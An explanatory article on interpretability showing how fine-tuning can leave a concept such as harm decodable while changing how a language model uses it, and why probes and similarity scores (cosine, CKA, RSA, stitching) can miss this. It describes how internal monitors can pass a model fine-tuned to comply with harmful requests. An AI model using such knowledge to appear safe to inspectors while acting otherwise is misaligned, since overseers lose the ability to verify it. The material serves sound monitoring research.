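# Stable concept representations with changed downstream use inside neural networks

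## How can a network keep a concept but use it differently?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, are trained in stages. Pretraining on large collections of text produces a base model, which developers then train further in a step they call fine-tuning or post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and later stages train it towards answers that people or other models prefer. The result is a successor, a model that starts from the base model's weights and may behave very differently.

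During pretraining, a network learns to represent many properties of its input, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a request is harmful. Further training can leave these representations in place but change how the network uses them. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) distinguishes encoding, in which a model builds an internal representation of a text, from readout, in which the model turns that representation into an answer. According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, and post-training mostly teaches format and style. If that is right, many changes in behaviour should come from the readout.

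### Activations, writers and readers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through several dozen layers. At each layer and each token position it computes an activation vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands of entries. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design in which every layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream:

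hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Aₙ + Mₙ

Here hₙ is the residual stream after layer n. Aₙ is the output of the layer's attention module, which carries information between token positions, and Mₙ is the output of its feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes the residual stream as a shared channel through which components exchange information. Information that an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a component in between cancels it.

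Take the concept "this request is harmful". In many cases a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a feature direction: a direction in the space of activation vectors along which the activations vary with the presence of the concept. The usual recipe for finding one is a difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activation vectors in each set to get m₁ and m₀, subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

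d = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

For a new request with activation vector h, d·h measures how strongly the concept is present. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies this method to 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, using the activation at each prompt's last token.

The choice of token affects which concept the activations reveal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, activations cluster by whether the model will refuse. The running example uses the harm direction from the end of the instruction.

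Describing a concept as a direction is a simplification, and Barez and colleagues list concepts that curved or other nonlinear structures describe better. Even where a direction works well, the network may also represent the concept in other places.

A writer is a component that sets how strongly a feature direction is present for a given input. For the harm direction, the writer might be an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention module) that detects the words "untraceable poison" and adds a multiple of d to the residual stream. A reader is a later component whose output depends on how strongly the direction is present, such as a feed-forward block that makes "I can't help with that" more likely when d·h is large. Writers, readers and the connections between them form a circuit when they carry out one computation together, here turning a harmful request into a refusal.

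### Tools for testing a direction

Researchers have four standard ways of examining the harm direction. One is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained separately from the model to predict from activation vectors whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that any later component uses it.

The other three tools intervene on the network. In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction, replacing h with h + αd, and observe how the output changes. When Zhao and colleagues steered harmless requests along the harm direction, the chat models they tested began to refuse them. Ablation removes the direction by replacing h with h − (d·h)d. If refusals of harmful requests then disappear, they depended on that direction. If they persist, the result is harder to interpret, since the network may have a second mechanism that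 produces the same behaviour.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. For example, one could store the activations from a harmful request, insert them while the model processes a harmless one, and see whether the model refuses. The two runs can also come from different models. Laubrock inserts activations from a base model into its successor, and vice versa, to find out which activations account for a change in behaviour.

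### One direction, three readers

The smallest case in which a concept survives and its use changes needs only one direction and one reader. Suppose that at some layer the whole activation vector is

h = a·d

where d is the harm direction, with length 1, and a is the strength of the concept. Let a be 3 for a request to make a poison and 0 for a cake recipe. A single reader has a weight vector r and outputs r·h, which the network uses as its refusal score.

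If r = 2d, the output is 2a, because d·d = 1. The poison request scores 6, which pushes the network towards refusing. If r = −2d, the output is −2a and the same request scores −6, so recognising harm pushes the network towards complying. If r is perpendicular to d, the output is 0 for any value of a, so the harm signal has no effect.

The activation vectors are the same in all three networks, so a probe that works on one works equally well on the others, and any measure of activation similarity gives a perfect match. Better probes or finer similarity scores would not distinguish the networks, because h does not depend on r. An intervention does distinguish them, since steering by one more unit of d raises the first network's output by 2, lowers the second's by 2 and leaves the third's unchanged.

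Training can move a network from the first case to the second without changing the representation. If L is the training loss and y is the reader's output, the gradient of L with respect to r is (∂L/∂y)·a·d, which is a multiple of d. If only the reader learns, a and d stay fixed and each step moves r along d. Enough steps in one direction take r from 2d through zero to −2d. Any part of r perpendicular to d stays the same.

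*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyses a larger version of this set-up. The network predicts the next token in an artificial language with nested production rules, where the right prediction depends on a hidden symbol higher up in the structure. A fixed encoder turns each context into a vector for that hidden symbol, and a trainable matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token. Fine-tuning then uses data that keep only some of the production rules. The first update to the matrix is proportional to the change in which tokens follow each hidden symbol. Because the vectors for different symbols are perpendicular, that update corrects the predictions for one symbol without disturbing those for another. The network stops producing what the new data leave out, while its encoding of the hidden symbol stays the same because the analysis holds the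 encoder fixed. The analysis therefore shows that behaviour can change through the readout alone, but in ordinary fine-tuning the encoder can change too.

The distinction matters most for value-relevant concepts, such as harm or honesty, which must influence a model's choices for it to act on the corresponding value. Finding that a model still represents harm does not show that the representation still guides its behavior. Zhao and colleagues report a case close to the toy example, in which fine-tuning designed to make models accept harmful instructions left the internal harm signal largely unchanged. An inspector who looked only for that signal would have passed those models. The inspector needs to know the representation's functional role, meaning what activates it and what it causes downstream in each context.

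### Four kinds of change

A changed reader is one of several things that can alter behaviour while a concept remains decodable. To compare them, we assume the network refuses whenever its refusal score is above 4, and we start from a base model with a = 3 and r = 2d.

| What changes in the successor | In the example | Refusal score for the poison request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a = 3, r = 2d | 6 |
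| The direction moves | the concept now lies 63° away from d, and the reader stays at 2d | 2.7 |
| The writers change | a falls to 0.5 | 1 |
| The readers change | r becomes −2d | −6 |
| A competing signal outweighs the concept | another component subtracts 8 | −2 |

The base model refuses and all four altered successors comply. Someone who watched only the answers could not tell which change had taken place.

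The 63° angle in the table comes from a measurement in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which tracks the direction that separates reasoning tasks from factual recall during GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The cosine between the old and new directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) fell to roughly 0.45 on average, although the two kinds of task remained decodable. A moved direction need not alter behaviour. If the reader rotates with it, the score in the example returns to 6, and only an outside probe that still uses the old direction works less well.

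How far directions move seems to vary. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), supervised fine-tuning shifted the directions of several alignment-relevant concepts, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards for answers that pass an automatic check) largely preserved them. This is in tension with the GRPO result, although the two studies don't strictly conflict because they tracked different concepts. We can't safely assume that reinforcement learning generally preserves directions.

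Supervised fine-tuning also compressed some of those directions: the averages for positive and negative examples moved closer together. In the toy example, this is a change in a, which the writers produce. Writers can also change more selectively, for instance by continuing to flag weapons but no longer flagging fraud. Such changes are easy to miss in the raw activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activation vectors before and after fine-tuning and found cosines above 0.96 throughout. It then passed the vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features. The cosine between the resulting lists of feature strengths dropped as low as 0.557. Some of that gap may come from the dictionary, since a sparse autoencoder sets weak features to zero and a small shift can switch one on or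 off. Still, raw vectors with a cosine of 0.96 can differ considerably in which features are active.

Laubrock's experiments with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", come closest to showing a real model in which a concept stays the same but the part of the network that reads it changes. In Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, probes separated true from false statements perfectly both before and after post-training. But the model's own answers rose from −0.88 in the base version to 4.54 after supervised fine-tuning on a measure of sensitivity to truth. On this measure, 0 is chance, negative values mean that the model ranks false statements as truer than true ones, and 4.54 is the maximum for this test.

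In a second model, OLMo 2, fine-tuning altered the representation of the statement itself, not just the components that read it. Inserting the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at layer 12, only at the statement's tokens, carried over 82% of the improvement. More generally, whether a component is a "reader" or a "writer" depends on the layer being examined. A component that reads the harm direction at layer 12 adds its own output to the residual stream, and that output is part of the activations from layer 13 onwards. A change to that component therefore counts as a changed reader when examined at layer 12 and as a changed writer when examined at layer 13.

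In the last row of the table, the concept, its writers and its readers are all unchanged. The harm signal still contributes 6 to the refusal score, but some other signal, perhaps one for following the user's instructions, now contributes −8. Clean demonstrations of this are hard to find. One candidate is *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), which writes a steering direction permanently into a model's weights and then fine-tunes the model. In some runs the behaviour largely reverted to what it had been before the edit, even though fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but about 93% of that change was of a kind that would not undo the edit. The old behaviour must therefore have returned in some other way. A competing signal would explain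 this, but so would readers that now respond differently to the edited direction, and measurements of the edited weights cannot distinguish the two.

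## Why can two networks have similar activations and behave differently?

To measure how much fine-tuning has changed a model, researchers often run the base and fine-tuned models on the same inputs and score how similar their activation vectors are. Two models can have a high similarity score and still behave differently, for two reasons. Fine-tuning may have changed a small part of the activations that downstream components depend on heavily. Or it may have changed those components themselves, in which case the activations they read don't show the change.

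### What the scores measure

Cosine similarity is the simplest score. If an input has activation vector h in the base model and h′ in the successor, then

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on length, so doubling h′ leaves it unchanged. It is sensitive to rotation, so it would fall if the successor kept the same information along different axes. This makes it a natural choice for comparing a model with its fine-tuned successor, since both start with the same axes. It is of little use for comparing two networks trained from separate random starting points, because their neurons come in an arbitrary order.

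Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing inputs with each other inside each network. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes how to compute the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, which gives one matrix per network, and then correlate the entries of the two matrices. If both networks place a bomb request near a poison request and far from a cake recipe, they score high even if their axes differ. RSA ignores different transformations depending on how the pairs are measured. With Euclidean distance, it ignores rotations, reflections and shifts of the whole set of points, and the correlation makes it ignore uniform rescaling too.

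Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares the layout of the inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a similarity score for neural networks. Let each row of a matrix X be the first network's activation vector for one input, let Y be the same for the second network, and subtract the mean from every column. The linear version, which most studies use, is

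CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator grows with the covariance between the neurons of one network and those of the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and the centring makes it ignore shifts.

Kornblith and colleagues chose a similarity score, CKA, that can change when an invertible linear map is applied to a representation. They proved that a score unaffected by every such map cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. They also argued that the relative size of directions carries information, since networks trained from different starting points tend to have similar directions of largest variance. CKA therefore gives those directions the most weight.

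Model stitching works differently, because it runs part of a second network. In *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023), the early layers of one network (the sender) process an input, a small map called the stitch transforms the result, and the later layers of another network (the receiver) produce the answer. Training changes only the stitch. If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver on its own, researchers usually call the two layers compatible.

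| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | old and new activation vector for each input | changes in length |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | distances between inputs within each network | rotation, reflection, shifts, uniform rescaling |
| Linear CKA | layout of the inputs, weighted towards high-variance directions | rotation, reflection, shifts, uniform rescaling |
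| Stitching with a linear map | accuracy after a trained translation | any invertible linear map, and whatever the task does not need |

### A swap that leaves the scores high

Suppose a layer has two neurons and receives two classes of input, A and B. In the base model, every A input has the activation vector (100, 1) and every B input has (100, −1). A readout with weights (0, 1) outputs only the second coordinate, which is 1 for A and −1 for B. Training then swaps the two vectors, so that A inputs have (100, −1) and B inputs have (100, 1).

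The cosine between each input's old and new activation is

(100 · 100 − 1 · 1) / (100² + 1²) = 9999 / 10001 ≈ 0.9998

If the classes are equally common, linear CKA is exactly 1. Centring removes the 100, and what remains differs only by a reflection, which does not affect CKA. The distances between inputs are also unchanged, so RSA detects no difference. A stitch would learn to flip the second coordinate, so stitching would indicate full compatibility. But the unchanged reader now gives the wrong answer for every input.

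Simple checks would detect the change in this case. A probe fitted to the base model's second coordinate would drop from 100% accuracy to 0% on the changed model. Subtracting the average activation, (100, 0), before taking the cosine would also reveal the change, because the cosine would drop from 0.9998 to −1. The raw cosine was high only because both classes share a large component that doesn't distinguish them.

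Neither remedy helps if training reverses how the network uses the activations downstream without changing the activations themselves. The table adds this case and one where both the activations and their use change.

| Successor | Activation for A | Reader | Output for A | Cosine with base | Linear CKA | Accuracy of the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (100, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
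| Classes swapped | (100, −1) | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.9998 | 1 | 0% |
| Reader reversed | (100, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Both | (100, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.9998 | 1 | 0% |

In the last two rows, the old probe is a poor guide to behaviour. It works perfectly on the network whose answers have all flipped and fails completely on the one whose answers haven't changed. No other measure of this layer's activations could detect the reversed reader either, for the same reason as in the example of one direction with three readers.

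The reversed reader does change later activations, since it writes −1 where the base model's reader wrote 1. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But detecting that difference requires a measure that is sensitive to it, and CKA ignores a change of sign in later layers too. The survey advises against using such measures on a network's outputs for a similar reason. Under a score that ignores the order of neurons, two classifiers would count as equivalent even if they assigned 100% confidence to different classes.

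### Large directions can drown out small ones

Linear CKA can also stay near 1 after a cruder change than the swap, which was an exact reflection and may seem contrived. Suppose the first coordinate varies with the topic of a request, so that four inputs sit at (100, 1), (100, −1), (−100, 1) and (−100, −1). If training erases the second coordinate, no probe can recover the class, but linear CKA is still 0.999999995, because the topic has 10,000 times the variance of the class and almost completely determines the score.

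*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) found the same weakness in trained networks. Removing the directions along which activations vary least hardly changed CKA, even when it made probes significantly less accurate. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) explained CKA's sensitivity to high-variance directions mathematically and showed that it can also cause the opposite error. If the activations for some inputs move far enough along one direction, linear CKA falls sharply, but the network's output can stay the same if the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction.

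Even with tens of thousands of inputs, moving a single activation vector very far away can bring CKA close to 0 while all the others remain unchanged. Davari and colleagues also optimised networks for a chosen CKA value and could make it high or low with little effect on the networks' behaviour. So a low score is no better evidence that behaviour has changed than a high score is that it hasn't.

### Stitching tests what a receiver can be made to do

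Stitching can also mislead because the stitch is trained, even though the receiver's own layers produce the answer. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one image classifier on plain patches of colour and another on greyscale handwritten digits. The digit classifier was 99.0% accurate on its own task. They then trained a stitch from the colour model into the digit model, using only the colour patches, and the combined network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried.

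The colour patches contain no digits, so the two networks cannot have been representing the same information. The stitch only had to learn which activations the digit model classifies as each digit and map each colour to one of them. Smith and colleagues also replaced the sender with noise. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, scattered 6,000 samples around each, and could stitch these into a digit classifier too.

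Hernandez and colleagues found that late layers of one image network stitched well into much earlier layers of another. This is odd if layers discard detail as they go. One explanation they offered is that the stitch gives the receiving network an input that works but is very different from its usual input. They tried to confirm this by measuring the distance between the stitched and usual inputs, but the results were inconclusive.

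*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the failure to standard stitching not accounting for which differences between inputs each model ignores. It proposes stricter training for the stitch, which requires the receiver to reproduce the activations it would have had on its own, from the stitching layer up to the second-last layer. This rules out some of the tricks because a correct final answer is no longer enough.

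For a base model and its successor, it is simpler to leave out the stitch. The two models start with the same axes, so one can insert the base model's activations directly into the successor, as Laubrock did with negated statements. In the toy example, the reversed reader would receive (100, 1) and output −1, making the change obvious. A trained stitch would have hidden the change by flipping the coordinate first.

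### Representation and function can come apart in both directions

The last row of the table, in which the classes and the reader both flip and the answers stay the same, is a special case of a general result. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here x is the input, W₁x is the hidden representation and W₂ maps it to the output ŷ. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden representation becomes QW₁x, but the output is still W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. In the table's double flip, Q keeps the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second.

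Besides flipping a sign, Q can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the distances between inputs' hidden activations and therefore the RSA and CKA scores. Networks with spare capacity can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ keeps it from affecting the output. Braun and colleagues derived the full set of weights that solve a given task perfectly and divided it into regions according to how much the task constrains the hidden layer.

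In some regions, the pairwise similarities between inputs depend on the network's particular weights. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-agnostic. They showed how freely such representations can vary using a task in which a network learns where 16 items, such as a pea, belong in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

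Other solutions are task-specific, meaning the training data fully determine the pairwise similarities. One group minimises the combined size of the hidden activations and readout weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where the columns of X are the training inputs. Another minimises the total size of the weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖². In the hierarchy task, solutions in the first group place items closer together when they are closer in the hierarchy. The individual activations can still look arbitrary, because the whole arrangement can be rotated or reflected.

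Two networks can have the same representations and compute different functions, as in the reversed reader example, where W₁ stays fixed and W₂ changes. Braun and colleagues conclude that a change in function can take place entirely in the downstream layers. Networks can also compute the same function with very different representations.

They also tested common comparison methods. How well linear regression predicted one network's hidden activations from another's depended mainly on which kinds of solution they were comparing, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) scores involving task-agnostic networks varied unpredictably, whether or not the functions matched. Scores between task-specific networks were stable, but even two networks that computed the same function got imperfect scores if they had minimised different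 quantities.

#### Drift without a change in behaviour

Neuroscientists study a related puzzle called representational drift, in which the brain activity that a stimulus produces in an animal can change over time although the animal's perception and behaviour seem stable. Braun and colleagues suggest that the brain may be moving among different settings that all compute the same function. They simulated this by repeatedly nudging a network's weights at random and returning them to a perfect solution. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed, but the network's output stayed correct.

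The network's readout tracked the changing representation, but the outside decoder did not. The simulation shows that behaviour can stay stable while the representation changes, but not that real brains drift in this way.

#### Which pressures tie a representation to its task?

Many representations remain possible even when a network must perform well on new data. Braun and colleagues show that networks can minimise error on a second dataset and still have task-agnostic representations. Requiring resistance to input noise doesn't narrow the choice either, because such noise passes through the product W₂W₁, which doesn't determine how the computation is divided between the two layers.

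Of the pressures examined, only noise in the weights forces a task-specific representation. An error in W₂ multiplies the hidden activations, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so the expected damage grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖².

In a linear network with one hidden neuron, minimizing sensitivity to weight noise fixes the size of the hidden activation but not its sign. Suppose the input is 1 and the output should be 4. The weights w₁ = 8 and w₂ = 0.5 give the right answer, and so do w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 2. The sum of squares is 64.25 for the first pair and 8 for the second, so the second is much less sensitive to noise in the weights. But w₁ = −2 and w₂ = −2 also give 4 with a sum of squares of 8, so the hidden activation could be either 2 or −2.

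Suppose that a different network should output −4. The weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −2 are as robust as possible for that task, and the hidden activation is 2, just as in the network that outputs 4. The general formula also implies that reversing the sign of every target leaves the pairwise similarities of the most robust solution unchanged. Even a task-specific representation is therefore not enough to tell whether a network refuses harmful requests or complies with them, because it reflects which inputs the task treats alike, and that grouping is the same under both policies.

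#### Does this hold for nonlinear networks?

Braun and colleagues checked their results on networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then adjusted the weights of one trained network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring its predicted label for every training image to stay the same.

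That experiment preserved only the labels. Another experiment used changes that leave the network's output on the training data exactly as it was, such as adding neurons whose output no later neuron uses, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes could also produce task-agnostic similarities. As in the linear case, the altered networks did as well as the originals on test images, but most lost accuracy faster when noise was added to the weights. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because the copies average out some of the noise.

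A two-layer digit classifier is much simpler than a language model, and the results show which solutions exist without establishing which ones training will find. Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training tends to favour small weights, which would push networks towards task-specific representations. Fine-tuning therefore shouldn't be expected to produce representations as contrived as the elephant example, but a readout can change without them.

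### Does similarity guarantee the same function?

Braun and colleagues say that representations can be similar without any similarity of function. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) appear to contradict this in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, where they prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity.

The proof rests on information theory. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of an input X. Almudévar and Ortega call them representationally similar if each contains everything the other contains about X, or in symbols

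I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

where I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about X for someone who already knows Z₁. They call the representations functionally similar for a task Y if the same holds with Y in place of X. When the input determines the right answer, anything a representation adds about Y it also adds about X. If neither representation adds anything about X, neither can add anything about Y, and the result follows.

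Under these definitions, the activations before and after the classes are swapped are similar in both senses, because each can be computed from the other. The network still gets every answer wrong. This is consistent with the definitions because Almudévar and Ortega define functional similarity by what perfect task heads (heads that extract all the available information) would predict, and they state that arbitrary heads need not agree. A perfect head for the swapped activations would have weights (0, −1), but the network's head still has weights (0, 1).

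The disagreement is over the word "functional". Almudévar and Ortega ask what an ideal reader could extract from a representation, while Braun and colleagues ask what the network's existing reader computes from it. Both results are correct. The first shows that a new reader could recover the harm signal from the successor, but an inspector has to examine the successor's existing readers to find out whether it still uses that signal.

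A more practical version of the theorem limits the readers' power, for example by allowing only linear ones. It still requires the family of allowed readers to be closed under composition, so that a reader can first undo the difference between the two representations and then compute its output. A family containing only the network's existing reader doesn't meet this condition.

Almudévar and Ortega also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained vision models. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. Many pairs with low representational similarity also met this threshold, which fits their claim that similarity is sufficient but not necessary. Stitching often worked in only one direction, so they recommend testing both.

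These experiments were very unlikely to find a reversed reader, because Almudévar and Ortega compared only models trained on the same dataset and allowed a trained stitching layer in every comparison of function. They also didn't include any transformers. Their results are good evidence that similar representations can support the same task, but they don't show that a fine-tuned language model still uses a representation the way its base model did.

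### How much did fine-tuning change Gemma's activations?

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, which found high raw cosines but much lower ones between sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, shows how far two measures can disagree about a real language model. Its author, Ruhaan Chopra, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-following model from Google, each on a different task. Three copies trained on 2,000 examples and the tool-calling copy on 50. Chopra used an SAE trained on the original model and kept it fixed throughout. The differences were largest at layer 22 of 26:

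| Fine-tuning task | Cosine of raw activations | Cosine of SAE feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557, but the pattern is the same either way. The gap was smaller at layer 7, where the sentence task had a raw cosine of 0.996 and a feature cosine of 0.874.

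Even a raw cosine of 0.96 leaves room for a substantial change. It corresponds to an angle of about 16°, so the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is 28% as long as the whole new vector. If most of an activation's length is common to all inputs, like the 100 in the toy example, a change of that size could be larger than the differences between inputs.

The SAE figures, however, probably exaggerate the change. Chopra's autoencoders use JumpReLU, which keeps a feature's strength if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to exactly 0 (*The Knowledge Microscope*, 2025). Suppose two features both have a threshold of 1, and fine-tuning moves their strengths from (1.02, 0.98) to (0.98, 1.02). The cosine between these pairs is 0.9992. Applying the thresholds turns the pairs into (1.02, 0) and (0, 1.02), and the cosine drops to 0.

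*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats this as a general weakness, in which inputs with similar meanings receive dissimilar feature vectors. It proposes to test for it by making small edits to the input text, which it assumes barely alter the meaning, and checking whether the features stay close. Chopra correctly argues that because the autoencoder is fixed, any change in its output must reflect a real change in the model, but how much the features change is still not a good measure of how much the model changed.

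Thresholds are unlikely to be the only cause of the gap. The autoencoder also subtracts a fixed vector from each activation before computing the features, which may remove some of the component that all inputs share. In the toy example, subtracting that component changed the cosine from 0.9998 to −1 without any thresholds. Some of Chopra's gap could have the same cause, and to that extent the raw score overstates the similarity and the autoencoder corrects it.

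The SAE also seems to magnify some small movements more than others, depending on their direction. In the table, training on refusals changed the raw activations slightly less than training on tool calls did (0.980 against 0.976), yet it changed the features much more (0.707 against 0.873). The layer and the autoencoder were the same in both cases. This comparison is only suggestive, because Chopra measured each model on texts from its own task, with just 13 for tool calling, and some texts may have more features close to their thresholds.

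Two controls would help separate these explanations. One is to recompute the raw cosine after subtracting the average activation. The other is to push the original activations in random directions by the same distance that fine-tuning moved them, and measure how far the feature cosine falls. If random pushes also lowered it to about 0.56, the low score would be little evidence of an effect specific to fine-tuning. Chopra reports neither control, nor any test of whether the altered features affected Gemma's answers.

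## What does a working probe show?

Similarity scores compare whole activation vectors, while a linear probe targets a single property. A developer who trained a harm probe on a base model can run it unchanged on the successor. If the probe works there, the successor still carries information about harm in a form the probe can detect.

### Harm probes on eight successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran this test on four base models with two successors each. One successor is the chat model that the base model's developer released. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a stronger reasoning model.

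The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in which both kinds contain alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and "How can I kill a person?" is its unsafe counterpart. Tsatsos averaged one layer's activation vectors over each prompt's last eight tokens and trained a logistic regression on the averages. The test prompts always came from categories left out of training.

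The measure of success is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Tsatsos also computed each model's harm direction as a difference of means and measured the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Change on the distilled model | Rotation | Change on the chat model | Rotation |
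|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The harm direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed only by −0.011 to +0.027, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. The probes also kept working on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, where the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Tsatsos used 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful from that benchmark.

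These figures can't rule out a modest loss. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval on XSTest includes losses of up to 0.045. Tsatsos warns that this interval is too narrow because the training sets for the different test categories overlap.

To test whether the rotation was specific to harm, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the harm direction, and it rotated the direction for prompt length further. So a rotation of 30° to 35° is not evidence that distillation affected the representation of harm in particular.

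Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because the activations of the available ones were almost identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. Testing a probe on them could not show whether it still works after a model changes.

### Why a probe can survive a rotation

A probe gives an activation vector x the score w·x + b, where w is its weight vector and b is a constant. Suppose further training adds to x a vector v perpendicular to w. The new score is w·(x + v) + b, which equals the old one because w·v = 0. Activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so they can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing a given probe's score. These directions span what Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call the probe-invisible subspace. For a collection of probes, this subspace contains the directions that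 all of them miss.

A simple model shows how much a probe's performance should drop when the harm direction does rotate relative to w. Suppose that the successor's activations for harmful and harmless prompts form two Gaussian clouds, each with standard deviation σ in every direction, and that their centres are d′σ apart along a unit vector u. A new probe trained on the successor would score prompts along u, where the separation is d′ standard deviations.

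The old probe scores them along its own direction, w, which we scale to length 1. If the angle between u and w is θ, the distance between the centres along w is

d′σ (u · w) = d′σ cos θ

The clouds are round, so the spread along w is still σ. The old probe therefore measures a separation of d′ cos θ, compared with d′ for the new probe.

To convert a separation into an AUC, take the score of a random harmful prompt and subtract that of a random harmless one. The difference is Gaussian with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

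AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the new probe has an AUC of 0.90, then d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.90) ≈ 1.81. At a rotation of 30°, the old probe keeps 87% of this, or 1.57, and its AUC is Φ(1.57/√2) ≈ 0.87, only about 0.03 lower. Even the 63° rotation of the reasoning direction described earlier would leave an AUC of about 0.72.

The distilled models did better than the formula predicts. In the table below, the predicted AUC comes from applying cos θ to the average AUC of a new probe trained on the distilled model.

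| Base model | cos θ | Share of separation kept | AUC of a new probe | Predicted AUC of the old probe | Actual AUC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.82 | 98% | 0.881 | 0.83 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 88% | 0.930 | 0.89 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 92% | 0.923 | 0.89 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.86 | 95% | 0.958 | 0.93 | 0.942 |

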